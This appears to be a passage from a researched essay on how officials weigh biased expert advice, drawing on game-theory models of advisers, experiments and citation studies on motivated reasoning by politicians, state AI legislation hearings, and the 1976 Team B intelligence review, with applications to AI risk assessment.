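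This works only if evidence can change the sceptic's mind. A sceptic who caught fewer than 18% of dangerous models, or raised false alarms about more than 6% of harmless ones, would be no use to this official. An adviser who never raises an alarm provides no information, despite being right 90% of the time in this example.

The result also depends on the official's threshold for acting. A 50% threshold makes sense if a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed danger is more than about 5.4 times as bad, the threshold should fall below about 16%, and the neutral adviser becomes the better choice. At a threshold of 1%, neither adviser helps. The official would put the probability of danger at 2.7% after an all-clear from the neutral adviser and 5.4% after one from the sceptic, and so would restrict the model anyway.

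An official this cautious would learn more from an adviser who leans towards alarm. Suppose that adviser clears half of harmless models but only 2% of dangerous ones. An all-clear would reduce the official's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous to 0.4%, low enough for the official to allow the release. Officials can therefore have good reason to consult people who share their leanings, because disagreement from such people is strong enough evidence to change a decision.

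### Why advice becomes vaguer as interests diverge

The sceptic in the example has a high standard of proof but doesn't try to mislead anyone. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, consider an adviser who knows the truth and chooses what to say in order to get a particular decision. The official can't check the advice but knows what the adviser wants. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

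Suppose an AI model's danger has a true value between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The official wants the strictness of the rules to match the danger, while the adviser always wants rules 10 points stricter. If the official believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to each. The official would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would start adding 20, and the figures would soon be useless to the official.

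In this example, the adviser can still give a credible report if it is vaguer, saying only whether the danger is above or below 30. The official then sets the rules at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 30, the adviser wants rules at 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The adviser therefore prefers the response to "low" when the danger is below 30 and the response to "high" when it is above 30, and so gains nothing by lying.

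An adviser who wanted rules only 2 points stricter could credibly distinguish five grades of danger, while one who wanted them 25 or more points stricter could convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel prove that, under certain conditions, the official does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) fixed mistakes in the proof that such graded reports exist, but the theorem itself was correct. The model suggests that an AI company with much to gain from releasing a product may be believable when it puts the product in a broad risk category, but not when it offers a precise estimate.

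Advisers who want the same thing as the official can also mislead. Stephen Morris describes an honest adviser who worries about looking biased. This adviser might find real evidence that a model is dangerous but play it down, so that the official won't take them for an alarmist and ignore them next time. If advisers care enough about their reputation, their advice conveys no information.

### Opposed advisers and paid advocates

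An obvious remedy for exaggeration is to consult somebody with the opposite bias. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan 2001) analyzes an official who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn. The official always gains by consulting both if their biases are opposed, but never if they are biased in the same direction. A government that asks known critics for a second assessment, as the US government did with Team B in 1976, relies on similar reasoning.

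An example on the scale from 0 to 100 shows how opposition can discipline an adviser. One adviser wants rules 10 points stricter than the danger warrants, and a sceptic wants them 10 points looser. The official asks the stricter adviser for a figure and adopts it, unless the sceptic proposes a figure more than 20 points lower, in which case the official adopts the sceptic's.

Suppose the true value is 50 and the stricter adviser says so. The sceptic would like 40 but can only accept 50 or propose a figure below 30. Any figure below 30 is further from 40 than 50 is, so the sceptic accepts 50. If the stricter adviser says 60 instead, the sceptic can propose a figure just below 40 and get almost exactly what they want. Exaggerating therefore leaves the stricter adviser with a lower figure than the 50 that telling the truth would have produced.

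This rule fails near the bottom of the scale. If the stricter adviser claims 15 when the truth is 5, the sceptic can't propose a figure more than 20 points lower. Krishna and Morgan prove that no simple arrangement of this kind reveals everything, but that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can.

Adding an adviser can also do harm. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) compares an adviser who shares the leader's politics but knows less with one who is better informed but more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, a leader who consults both may do better to drop the political ally, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader does better to drop the informed adviser instead. Governments face a version of this choice when they decide how much to rely on AI companies, which know the most about their own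 models.

In all these cases the advisers already have their information. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how an official can get people to look for information when rewards can depend only on the final decision. Suppose one search might find evidence for stricter AI rules, and a separate search might find evidence for looser ones. Each costs $1 million and has a 40% chance of success. The rules stay as they are if both searches fail, and also if both succeed, because the evidence then cancels out.

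A single investigator who earns a bonus whenever the rules change has a 40% chance of earning it after one search, and only 48% after two. An official would have to offer a $12.5 million bonus to make the second search worthwhile, and would pay $6 million on average for $2 million of work. The official could instead hire an advocate for each side and give each a bonus if the rules move their way. Each advocate would win 24% of the time, so a bonus of about $4.2 million would be enough, and the official would pay the two a total of $2 million on average. Advocates may hide evidence that hurts their own side, but their opponents have a reason to find it.

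### When rival advice fails

These arguments for rival advice depend on several assumptions:

- The advisers know the truth, or can find evidence that bears on it.
- They lean in opposite directions, and the official knows roughly how far.
- Each can respond to what the other says.
- The official hasn't yet decided and will act on what they learn.

Dewatripont and Tirole's model of paid advocates also requires that the official can promise payments that depend on the outcome, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. Few governments could pay scientists a bonus for winning an argument. Companies and campaign groups already have such an incentive because they gain or lose from the policy itself, but they don't have equal money to spend on research.

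Whether anyone can check the advisers' claims matters a great deal. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap-talk models, in which people can say anything, with models in which they can withhold information but not lie. Some evidence about AI can be checked. If a company reports that its model failed to break into a test network, a government laboratory with access to the model can repeat the test. If the company ran the test but won't release the result, officials can reasonably suspect bad news.

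Nobody can check a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 in this way. In Krishna and Morgan's model, opposed advisers discipline each other because both know the true value, so the sceptic objects only to exaggeration. A real sceptic would also object to an alarmed expert's honest estimate. An official could have learned from the two groups' arguments in 2023 why they disagreed, but couldn't have worked out the true probability.

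Advisers with opposing views can't correct an error in data they both rely on. If a company's evaluation fails to detect a dangerous ability, a sceptic and an alarmed expert who both read the results may agree that the model lacks it. Their agreement adds little evidence beyond the original test, though it looks impressive because they normally disagree. A rival team is more useful if it can run its own tests on the model.

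Officials may also choose advisers to win support for a decision they have already made. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) models an official who wants to learn whether a policy is worthwhile but also has to persuade a legislature. Suppose the net benefit of a proposed AI law is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and the official wants to pass it if the benefit is above −2. The best adviser to learn from has the same standard. But legislators can infer only that the benefit is between −2 and 10, or 4 on average, from that adviser's recommendation. If the deciding legislator requires an expected benefit of 5, the law fails. A recommendation from a warier adviser, who supports the law only if the benefit is above 2, raises the expected benefit to 6, and the law passes.

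The legislators in this model know each adviser's leanings, so an adviser who would always recommend the law persuades nobody. In practice, an official can gain by promoting a loyal adviser if the public mistakes that person for an independent expert, and a government title makes the mistake more likely. Even an official who doesn't hand-pick advisers may get slanted information. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) finds that the information people give a sufficiently biased policymaker takes on the policymaker's bias.

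When a sceptical official appoints a sceptical adviser, outsiders can't tell from the appointment alone whether the official wants information or political cover. They can ask in advance what the adviser would have to report for the official to change course. If no report would change the official's course, the official isn't consulting the adviser to learn. Outsiders can also watch what happens to the adviser after an unwelcome finding.

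### What the models can establish

A single counterexample from a model can disprove a general rule. Calvert's result shows that neutral advisers aren't always best, and Krishna and Morgan's result shows that adding more experts doesn't always help. Neither result shows how often real officials choose advisers for good reasons. Myers analyses three historical foreign policy decisions, but so few cases can only illustrate the theory.

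Using the models to choose an adviser on AI would also require numbers that nobody has. The worked example assumes that the sceptic would recognize half of the serious dangers. No one can measure that rate for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. A sceptic who has never warned of one could be accurate or unable to recognize the danger. Officials can measure the rate for smaller events, but they would then have to assume that the adviser would recognize a catastrophe as reliably.

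## What experiments and citation records show about how officials use evidence

In formal models of advice, officials read each report correctly and change their minds by the right amount. Researchers have given real officials evidence in controlled experiments to test whether they do the same. Others have tallied which research is cited in official documents and who testifies to legislatures.

### Reading evidence that contradicts a belief

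In November 2014 researchers in Denmark invited all 2,445 of the country's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. Councillors decide whether public bodies or private companies run many local services, and they disagree strongly about which is better. The survey asked for their views on this, and later showed them invented figures on how satisfied parents were with two schools. The figures gave numbers of parents rather than percentages, so councillors had to work out the satisfaction rates themselves. For example, if 84 of 100 parents like one school and 150 of 200 like another, the second has more satisfied parents but a lower satisfaction rate, 75% against 84%.

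Some councillors compared figures for two schools labelled A and B. About three-quarters picked the better one, and their politics made no difference. Others saw the same kind of figures with one school labelled public and the other private. Across this experiment and a parallel one on road maintenance, an estimated 84–98% of councillors answered correctly when the figures fully supported their views, but only 38–61% did when the figures most contradicted them. Danish citizens who took the same test showed a bias of similar size.

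The researchers expected more evidence to help, so they gave all the councillors another set of figures, on patients recovering from surgery. Some saw results for one type of injury and others for three or five, always with the same provider ahead. When the private provider did better, the gap between its natural supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one result to 50 with five. The extra results helped councillors who already agreed with them, while the others did about as badly as before. The gap also grew when the public provider was ahead, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.

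The researchers thought motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the answer they want, was a more likely explanation for the councillors' answers than earlier knowledge. A councillor who knows a lot about local schools might have good reasons to distrust a single table, and the rational official in the models also gives weight to earlier knowledge. But the survey asked only which provider did better in the figures shown, and more figures pointing the same way should not have widened the gap.

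Making politicians explain their judgments, a possible remedy for this bias, made it worse in a related experiment. In it, 889 councillors compared two providers of care for the elderly, and some knew beforehand that they would have to write an argument to persuade someone who disagreed. Without this requirement, the share of correct answers ranged from 57% among councillors whose views the figures most contradicted to 92% among those whose views the figures most supported. With it, the range widened to 44–98%. Among ordinary citizens, the requirement seemed to reduce the bias, though that result was only marginally significant.

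In a separate test, the requirement led politicians to spend 21% longer reading the information. The added bias came from councillors who had been in office for at least five years, while recently elected ones showed no such effect. The experienced councillors cited the figures when the figures suited them, and otherwise more often brought up something else, such as staff training. The instructions asked for an argument that would win over an opponent, so the experiment shows the effect of preparing to defend a position. Officials who have to say in advance what evidence would change their minds face a different task and might respond differently.

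Despite these results, evidence may still change politicians' minds. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, who worked on the first Danish study and draw on it here, expect politicians to accept evidence eventually, because few can stay credible while denying unambiguous facts for years. That is their opinion rather than a finding, and evidence about AI catastrophe is far from unambiguous. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* cites several experiments in which partisan citizens shifted their views towards information that contradicted them. It also notes that scholars still dispute whether partisan motives explain the cases where people resist.

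The councillors did much better when they couldn't tell which answer would help their side. An agency could use this by showing officials a model's test results before telling them which company built the model or which policy the results favour, though this would work only for officials who couldn't guess.

### Good news and uncertain estimates

The Danish tables had one right answer, but officials more often receive uncertain estimates. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly government programme officers and ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment, saw the results of two hypothetical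 studies, and then revised the probabilities.

This let Vivalt and Coville calculate how much weight each person gave the new evidence. Someone who expected a rise of 2 percentage points, saw results averaging 4 and then expected 3 gave the evidence a weight of one half. People gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected than to results that were worse. The difference in weight was 0.17 in a sample that allowed for some noise. It was only 0.08, and not statistically significant, when the researchers kept only weights between 0 and 1. Just 55% of answers fell in that range. The rest moved away from the evidence or overshot it, so many respondents may have misunderstood the task or used some other rule.

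Respondents also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise an estimate is, although this result was statistically significant in only one of three tests. Vivalt and Coville simulated how both habits would affect someone who read six typical studies. That person would expect a rise of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for an unbiased reader, and would be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

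Policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than researchers did, and were more confident in their expectations, despite knowing less about the studies. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how they treated new evidence. The sample had too few policymakers to detect a small difference, but the results don't support the idea that researchers update without bias and officials don't.

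In one part of the experiment, respondents divided a small budget of real money between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the organizers would carry out one randomly selected person's choice. Here they did respond to uncertainty. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash payments gave that option 8.4 percentage points less and gave research 5.7 points more. Respondents may therefore handle uncertainty better when they choose what to do than when they fill in probabilities. They also took more account of precision when they saw the number of people studied instead of a confidence interval.

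If officials treated AI risk in the same way, a reassuring model evaluation would change their views more than an alarming one. The experiment can't confirm this, because it covered programmes that people hoped would succeed, not dangers.

### Expert information and stories about AI

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on what gets officials' attention. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, and randomly varied the message. Some emails gave expert information with a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. The rest gave only basic information about the think tank. The researchers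 recorded who clicked on the material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

Emails with stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the basic email, and emails with expert information did about equally well. Emails about ethics and social harm worked as well as emails about the economy and foreign competition among legislators of both parties. Legislators were more likely to respond if their state hadn't yet passed AI laws, or if their legislature had more staff and resources. Legislatures with more staff and resources probably need outside help least.

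The 30% is a relative increase. It could mean a rise from 10% of legislators to 13%, or from 1% to 1.3%, and the first would matter a good deal more in practice. A click also indicates interest rather than agreement, so the experiment doesn't show whether a story would have been more persuasive than an expert assessment that contradicted it.

Trials on other subjects suggest that a message's effect depends on whose story it tells and who reads it. According to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, legislators clicked more often on a fact sheet about substance use when the sender told their own story, but someone else's story didn't help and sometimes put them off. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports that adding such data made Democrats more likely to open a message but had no effect on Republicans.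 Both stories in the AI experiment were about other people or countries, so the Penn State result may not carry over to a new subject like AI.

### Devil's advocates and structured methods

If officials favour evidence that suits them, a government might appoint someone to argue the other side. In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier laboratory experiments on this idea. Some participants received only an expert's recommendation. Others also received a critique from a devil's advocate, who attacks the recommendation's assumptions. In a third method, dialectical inquiry, participants received a rival plan built on opposite assumptions.

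In a meta-analysis, Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with the expert's recommendation alone, but found no clear evidence that dialectical inquiry also helped. A second assessment from an outside team looks more like dialectical inquiry, because the team reaches its own conclusion as well as criticizing the first one. The meta-analysis therefore supports appointing a critic more than appointing a rival team. But laboratory decisions have known good answers and no political consequences, so the results are only a rough guide to how either would work in government.

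In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member really disagreed with groups in which someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any of three versions of the assigned role did. In related work, an assigned advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Calvert's model of biased advice offers one reason: if somebody must object whatever the facts are, the objection carries no information about those facts. A critic assigned to object can still point out a real flaw, but listeners have to judge it for themselves.

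Intelligence agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods meant to expose weak reasoning. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list the possible explanations, score each piece of evidence against every one, and look for explanations to reject. Mandeep Dhami, David Mandel and colleagues tested it on fifty intelligence analysts and published the results in 2018 and 2019. Analysts who had learned the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who did not.

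Simple arithmetic worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61%. The task had a correct answer that all the analysts could work out from the same information. Averaging removes the mistakes that individuals make in different directions, but not an error they share.

### Which research each party cites

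Experiments control what officials see, but officials normally choose much of their own evidence. Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined those choices in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (*Science*, April 2025). They collected 49,345 reports and hearing records from US congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. They then matched the 424,199 references to science in these documents with a database of scientific papers.

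Citing science became more common in both parties. The share of documents that cited at least one paper grew from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, its documents cited an average of 196 more papers over the next two years, which makes it less likely that the gap between the parties simply reflects which subjects the committees cover.

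The two parties also rarely cited the same papers. Only 5–6% of the papers had citations from both sides, but this figure exaggerates the divide because a paper with a single citation can't be shared. Furnas and colleagues therefore looked separately at papers with at least two citations. They also randomly reshuffled the citations between the parties to estimate how much overlap to expect if party made no difference. For example, if each party made half of all citations, a paper with two citations would have one from each side half the time by chance.

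| Papers with at least two citations | Cited by both sides | Expected if party made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| Ideological think tanks | 20.5% | 50.6% |

Different priorities explain part of this, but the overlap remained low when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. Two think tank papers on the minimum wage, one from the left and one from the right, cited 62 scientific papers between them, only one of which appeared in both. The left-leaning paper cited research on who gains from a higher minimum wage, and the other cited research on lost jobs. Even if every cited study were sound, a reader of either paper would see only one side of the evidence.

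Trust may also play a part. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and others close to policy, 96% of Democrats said they at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Most scientists in the United States are Democrats, and they may choose subjects more useful to Democratic committees. The citation records can't separate these explanations.

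The citation counts also do not show that Republicans use less evidence overall. Republicans may draw on sources that the databases miss, although a preliminary check found no sign that their committees relied more on witnesses from outside universities and research bodies. Much of the congressional material consists of transcripts and witness statements, so the counts partly reflect selective amplification through committees' choice of witnesses, as well as what legislators read.

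*Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, a follow-up study (Furnas and Wang, 2026), examined the few papers that both parties cite. These papers tend to be older, are less often preprints, and have far more citations from other scientists. Computer science had only 20–25% of the shared citations expected by chance, while economics and energy had about half. The congressional records end in early 2021, before most of the argument over frontier models, so they provide little evidence about today's AI research. But much of that research is recent and appears first as preprints, which puts it at a disadvantage if papers need time and a scientific reputation to reach both parties.

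### Who testifies on AI, and when parties divide

AI was not a strongly partisan subject at first. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied four cases of state AI legislation passed between 2019 and 2022. Of the survey respondents, 65% preferred to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators (about 2%) responded, and they may have cared about AI more than their colleagues did.

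Republicans ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to the federal government and international bodies. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more in-house AI expertise. Legislators who don't support this would depend more on what companies tell them. The parties were equally willing to hear from academics on specific questions, such as AI's ethical effects or national security.

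Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new subject into a party fight: how people define the problem, what remedy they propose, who takes part, and which older policy area it gets attached to. Idaho's 2019 law on software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial shows how the definition of the problem can matter. The bill originally required proof that such software was free of bias. When that met resistance, its Republican sponsor shifted the argument from bias to secrecy. The final version, which only gave the public access to the data and documents behind the software, passed unanimously.

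The trade association for bail bond companies, which lose business when courts release more defendants without bail, also played a central part in drafting the bill. In Illinois, members of both parties backed a 2019 law making employers tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Agreement on this mild rule hid disagreement about stronger ones, and two years later a small group of Republicans opposed an amendment that made some employers report the race of applicants.

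Two Colorado bills, for which the researchers counted witnesses, allow a comparison of who testified.

| Bill | Witnesses in favour | Witnesses against or seeking major changes | Republican vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in insurance pricing, 2021 | 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups | 10 insurance associations, 2 chambers of commerce, 2 insurance agents | Against, on party lines |
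| Facial recognition, 2022 | Witnesses including 6 academics | An industry association and the company Clearview AI | Divided |

No academics testified on the insurance bill. Some testified on the second bill the following year, which may have helped win over some Republicans. But the second bill also mostly restricted police and schools rather than private business, and the organizations that used the technology did not unite against it, so it's unclear from these two bills which difference mattered.

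Legislators did not have to choose between rival academic assessments at either hearing. The first hearing had no academics, and all six at the second supported the bill. Whoever decided which experts would appear, along with the experts who chose not to come, had already limited what legislators could compare.

### Where the two kinds of evidence agree

The experiments and citation records suggest that people in politics use evidence more when it supports their side, and that more evidence doesn't necessarily bring the sides together. In Denmark, extra results helped mainly the councillors who already agreed with them. In Washington, both parties cited more science over 25 years, but the overlap between what they cited hardly changed. Choosing different sources doesn't fully explain the divide, because councillors in the experiments disagreed about the same table.

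The Danish councillors' survey answers had no political or practical consequences. A councillor with months to decide, and staff to check the figures, might do better than one who spends half a minute on a table. The survey also used invented figures that had a correct interpretation. When officials compare assessments of AI risk, there is often no correct answer, which leaves more room for their preferences but also makes it harder to show that anyone has misread the evidence.

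Citations show which sources people quoted in real political work, but not whether those sources persuaded them. A committee may decide first and look for references afterwards, or a legislator may change their mind because of a paper that no document mentions. Classified briefings and private conversations leave no citations, yet an adviser with direct access to a president can have more influence in them than in any hearing.

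## Second threat assessments from outsiders: 1976 and 1998

In 1976 and again in 1998, outsiders studied the American government's secret evidence about a foreign missile threat and wrote their own assessment. Critics who thought the intelligence agencies were underrating the threat had persuaded the government to allow this. Historians can now check how accurate the rival assessments were, because the government has declassified many of the papers and enough time has passed to see which weapons the Soviet Union, North Korea and Iran built.

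### Why the critics wanted a second assessment

Every year in the mid-1970s the agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. It could influence the defence budget and arms control talks, but its record was poor. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the old estimates with later counts. In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the agencies thought it might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. In 1964 they erred the other way, predicting that it would have 400 to 700 by mid-1970, when it had 1,371.

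The agencies had corrected this mistake by the early 1970s, but conservatives who opposed détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, still distrusted them. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, took up the complaint. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis". According to the State Department's collection of official documents, *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, Henry Kissinger told Ford that the board was overdoing the subject a bit, but that the estimates could be improved.

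William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted with the unanimous support of the agencies' chiefs. He suggested that the board first examine the estimate then in preparation. The board did so, found weaknesses, and repeated its request in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and Ford was fighting off a challenge from the right wing of his party in an election year. Cahn, in *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*, regards the exercise as a concession to that wing. But Cahn was an arms control official in the next administration, and the board had been making its case since before the election year, so politics may explain the timing of the exercise better than it explains the idea for it. On 26 May Bush approved draft rules for the experiment, writing "Let her fly!! OK" on the note in which an aide had asked for his approval.

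### Fair rules and a one-sided panel

Cherne, the board's new chairman, set out the rules in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*. Three panels, known as Team B, would examine the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic objectives. They would see the same information as the agencies' analysts, called Team A, and finish their drafts at the same time. The two sides would then exchange drafts, meet to defend them, revise them and comment on each other's work in writing. Nobody was to look for a compromise. Selected officials would receive the usual estimate and a separate volume with the rival papers and both sides' comments.

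The rules gave the official analysts a right of reply but didn't require balanced panels. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet objectives, which soon became the best known. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organizers had "deliberately selected" people who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The ten members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

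The panel's instructions also favored an alarming conclusion. It had to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the agencies believed, and able advocates can make a good case for many unlikely claims. By Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, reassurance from this panel would have been much more informative than alarm, which anyone could have predicted from the list of members.

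The panel had only twelve weeks, and some members had less. It acknowledged that this was too little time for such a complex subject and that the report had flaws as a result.

### How the panel reasoned

Pipes and his colleagues thought the agencies relied too heavily on satellites and intercepted signals. These can help analysts count missiles, but they reveal little about what a government wants the missiles for. The panel argued that analysts had filled this gap by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that a foreign government thinks like their own. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they supposed that Soviet leaders built nuclear weapons only to deter an attack.

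The panel read Soviet military writings differently, concluding that Soviet leaders wanted forces that could fight and win a nuclear war and hoped to use this strength to dominate other countries without one. It also complained that the agencies judged each Soviet programme separately. It argued that civil defence, hardened command posts and new missiles together suggested preparation for war, even if each might look unimportant alone. The panel thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

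The criticism of mirror-imaging had some merit. Garthoff, who dismisses most of the panel's conclusions, thinks the same habit had led analysts to underestimate Soviet medium-range forces in the 1950s and 1960s. Americans cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, so they were slow to see why Moscow wanted so many medium-range weapons for use in Europe and Asia.

Pipes's panel was much less careful about the evidence for particular weapons. American missile submarines were hard to detect by sound, and Soviet scientists were studying other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or its effect on the earth's magnetic field. The agencies had seen no working system. The panel found the absence "difficult to understand" after so much research, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one.

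This inference is wrong because a failed search can't make a weapon more likely to exist, even if good concealment makes the search almost worthless as evidence. Suppose analysts put the chance that a secret system exists at 20%, and think they would have a 50% chance of noticing it if it did. If they look and find nothing, their estimate should fall to about 11%. If they would have only a 10% chance of noticing it, their estimate should still fall slightly, to about 18%.

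The panel made a sounder objection on the same subject. The agencies had written that the Soviet Union had little chance of detecting and tracking submarines in the open ocean over the next ten years, though they admitted knowing little about its research. The panel thought this too confident and asked for a review by scientists with no stake in the result.

The panel treated a new bomber, the Backfire, in a similar way. CIA analysts thought the aircraft's main targets were in Europe and China. The panel conceded that the Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft and that its crews had seldom practised refuelling in flight, which supported the CIA's view. But it argued that a refuelled Backfire could reach the United States, and that the Soviet Union would soon have too many of them for regional use alone. The argument about numbers depended on the panel's own forecast of perhaps 500 aircraft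 by early 1984. Just over 20 were in service when the panel made that forecast.

### The debate, the leaks and the official estimate

The fullest early review is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee found that the two technical panels made a constructive contribution and that they and the agencies' analysts learned from each other. The debate over Soviet objectives went badly. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to argue with prestigious and articulate opponents, and neither side gave much ground on the broader issues.

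Paul Warnke, an arms control expert quoted in the Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, thought this should have been obvious in advance. He agreed that outsiders might usefully assess what Soviet weapons could do, but considered it impractical to get useful results from an "independent" analysis of what Soviet leaders wanted. The uneven results fit his view. But only Pipes's panel covered Soviet objectives, and its members were also picked for their opinions, so a balanced panel might have done better.

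The committee still considered outside review legitimate and agreed that the estimates needed it. It objected that the choice of panel members had "predetermined" the conclusions about Soviet objectives. It also found that the panel had spent much of its time attacking old estimates, although the organizers had agreed that it would write an alternative to parts of the new estimate. The committee recommended broader panels under closer supervision. It deliberately did not judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

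One of its criticisms is that the organizers treated the agencies as doves, although analysts from the CIA, the State Department and the armed forces held a wide range of views. A one-sided panel therefore faced a group that had already tried to weigh both sides, unlike the two opposed advisers in Krishna and Morgan's formal model of rival advice. An official who took the midpoint between the two assessments would have ended up closer to the hawks than the evidence warranted.

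Senator Gary Hart, who added his own statement to the report, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for pressure to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that agencies could already print their dissents. Air Force intelligence had been doing so, and its chief, George Keegan, was among those who briefed Pipes's panel. Some of the warnings the panel presented as outside opinion had therefore already reached officials.

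Details leaked to the press, against the instructions of both Bush and Cherne. In December 1976 *The New York Times* carried a claim that the outsiders had turned the official estimate around 180 degrees. The committee found the claim incorrect and never established who had leaked the details. Newspaper readers saw only a garbled, one-sided account, while the official analysts' replies remained secret.

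According to Garthoff, the panel made the CIA's drafters more cautious about Soviet aims and encouraged like-minded officers in military intelligence, but caused no major change. The main text of the 1976 estimate described Soviet leaders as hoping that their forces would give them more freedom to act abroad. The military services dissented, arguing that Moscow was working towards a dominant position in the world, while the State Department dissented in the opposite direction. By March 1980, the main text again described rough parity between US and Soviet forces.

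### What later records showed

Most of the panel's specific claims proved to be wrong, and they erred towards greater danger.

| Subject | Pipes's panel in 1976 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | Perhaps 500 | 235 |
| Finding submarines without using sound | Soviet forces might already have a system | No such system emerged |
| Medium-range SS-20 missiles | Could be converted to intercontinental range | None were converted |
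| Military spending | No sign that the civilian economy would restrain it | Growth of about 2% a year from 1976, with almost none in weapons purchases |
| Civil defence | Could keep casualties in a nuclear war to an acceptable level; the Soviet goal was under 10 million | The CIA estimated at least 40 million, including 15 million dead |

Garthoff is not a neutral judge, since he took part in the arms control talks that the panel's members attacked. But many of his figures come from an internal CIA review of 1989, and the bomber count doesn't depend on anyone's politics. The civil defence figure is a weaker check than the others because it comes from a rival estimate and was never tested in a war.

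The agencies also made serious mistakes. From 1977 to 1980 they overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, as Team B had, because tests in late 1977 and early 1978 seemed to go better than expected. They believed that the main American land-based missiles would be vulnerable to a surprise attack by 1980 or 1981. In the mid-1980s, after lowering their estimate of Soviet accuracy, they moved that date to the early 1990s. Every year from 1974 to 1986 they expected the Soviet Union to modernize its forces faster than it did. An official who trusted the agencies over Pipes's panel would have judged the Soviet threat more accurately but still overestimated it.

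In May 1976, before the panels had started work, the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, told Ford that the agencies had underestimated the cost of Soviet forces and overestimated their efficiency, and that the revision made no difference to the forces' strength. The Soviet Union was paying more than Americans had thought for the same weapons, so the higher estimate did not prove the critics right. For several years afterwards, the CIA believed that this spending was growing by 4–5% a year, but its analysts cut the figure to about 2% in 1982.

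### Was the panel right about Soviet doctrine?

Pipes's defenders care more about his argument that Soviet commanders planned to fight a nuclear war than about the bombers. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) argues that American scientists had convinced themselves that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterrence, and that Soviet scientists they met at conferences had encouraged this belief. He points out that Soviet officers wrote for one another about striking first and winning. Because the state strictly censored their journals, he took these articles as official policy.

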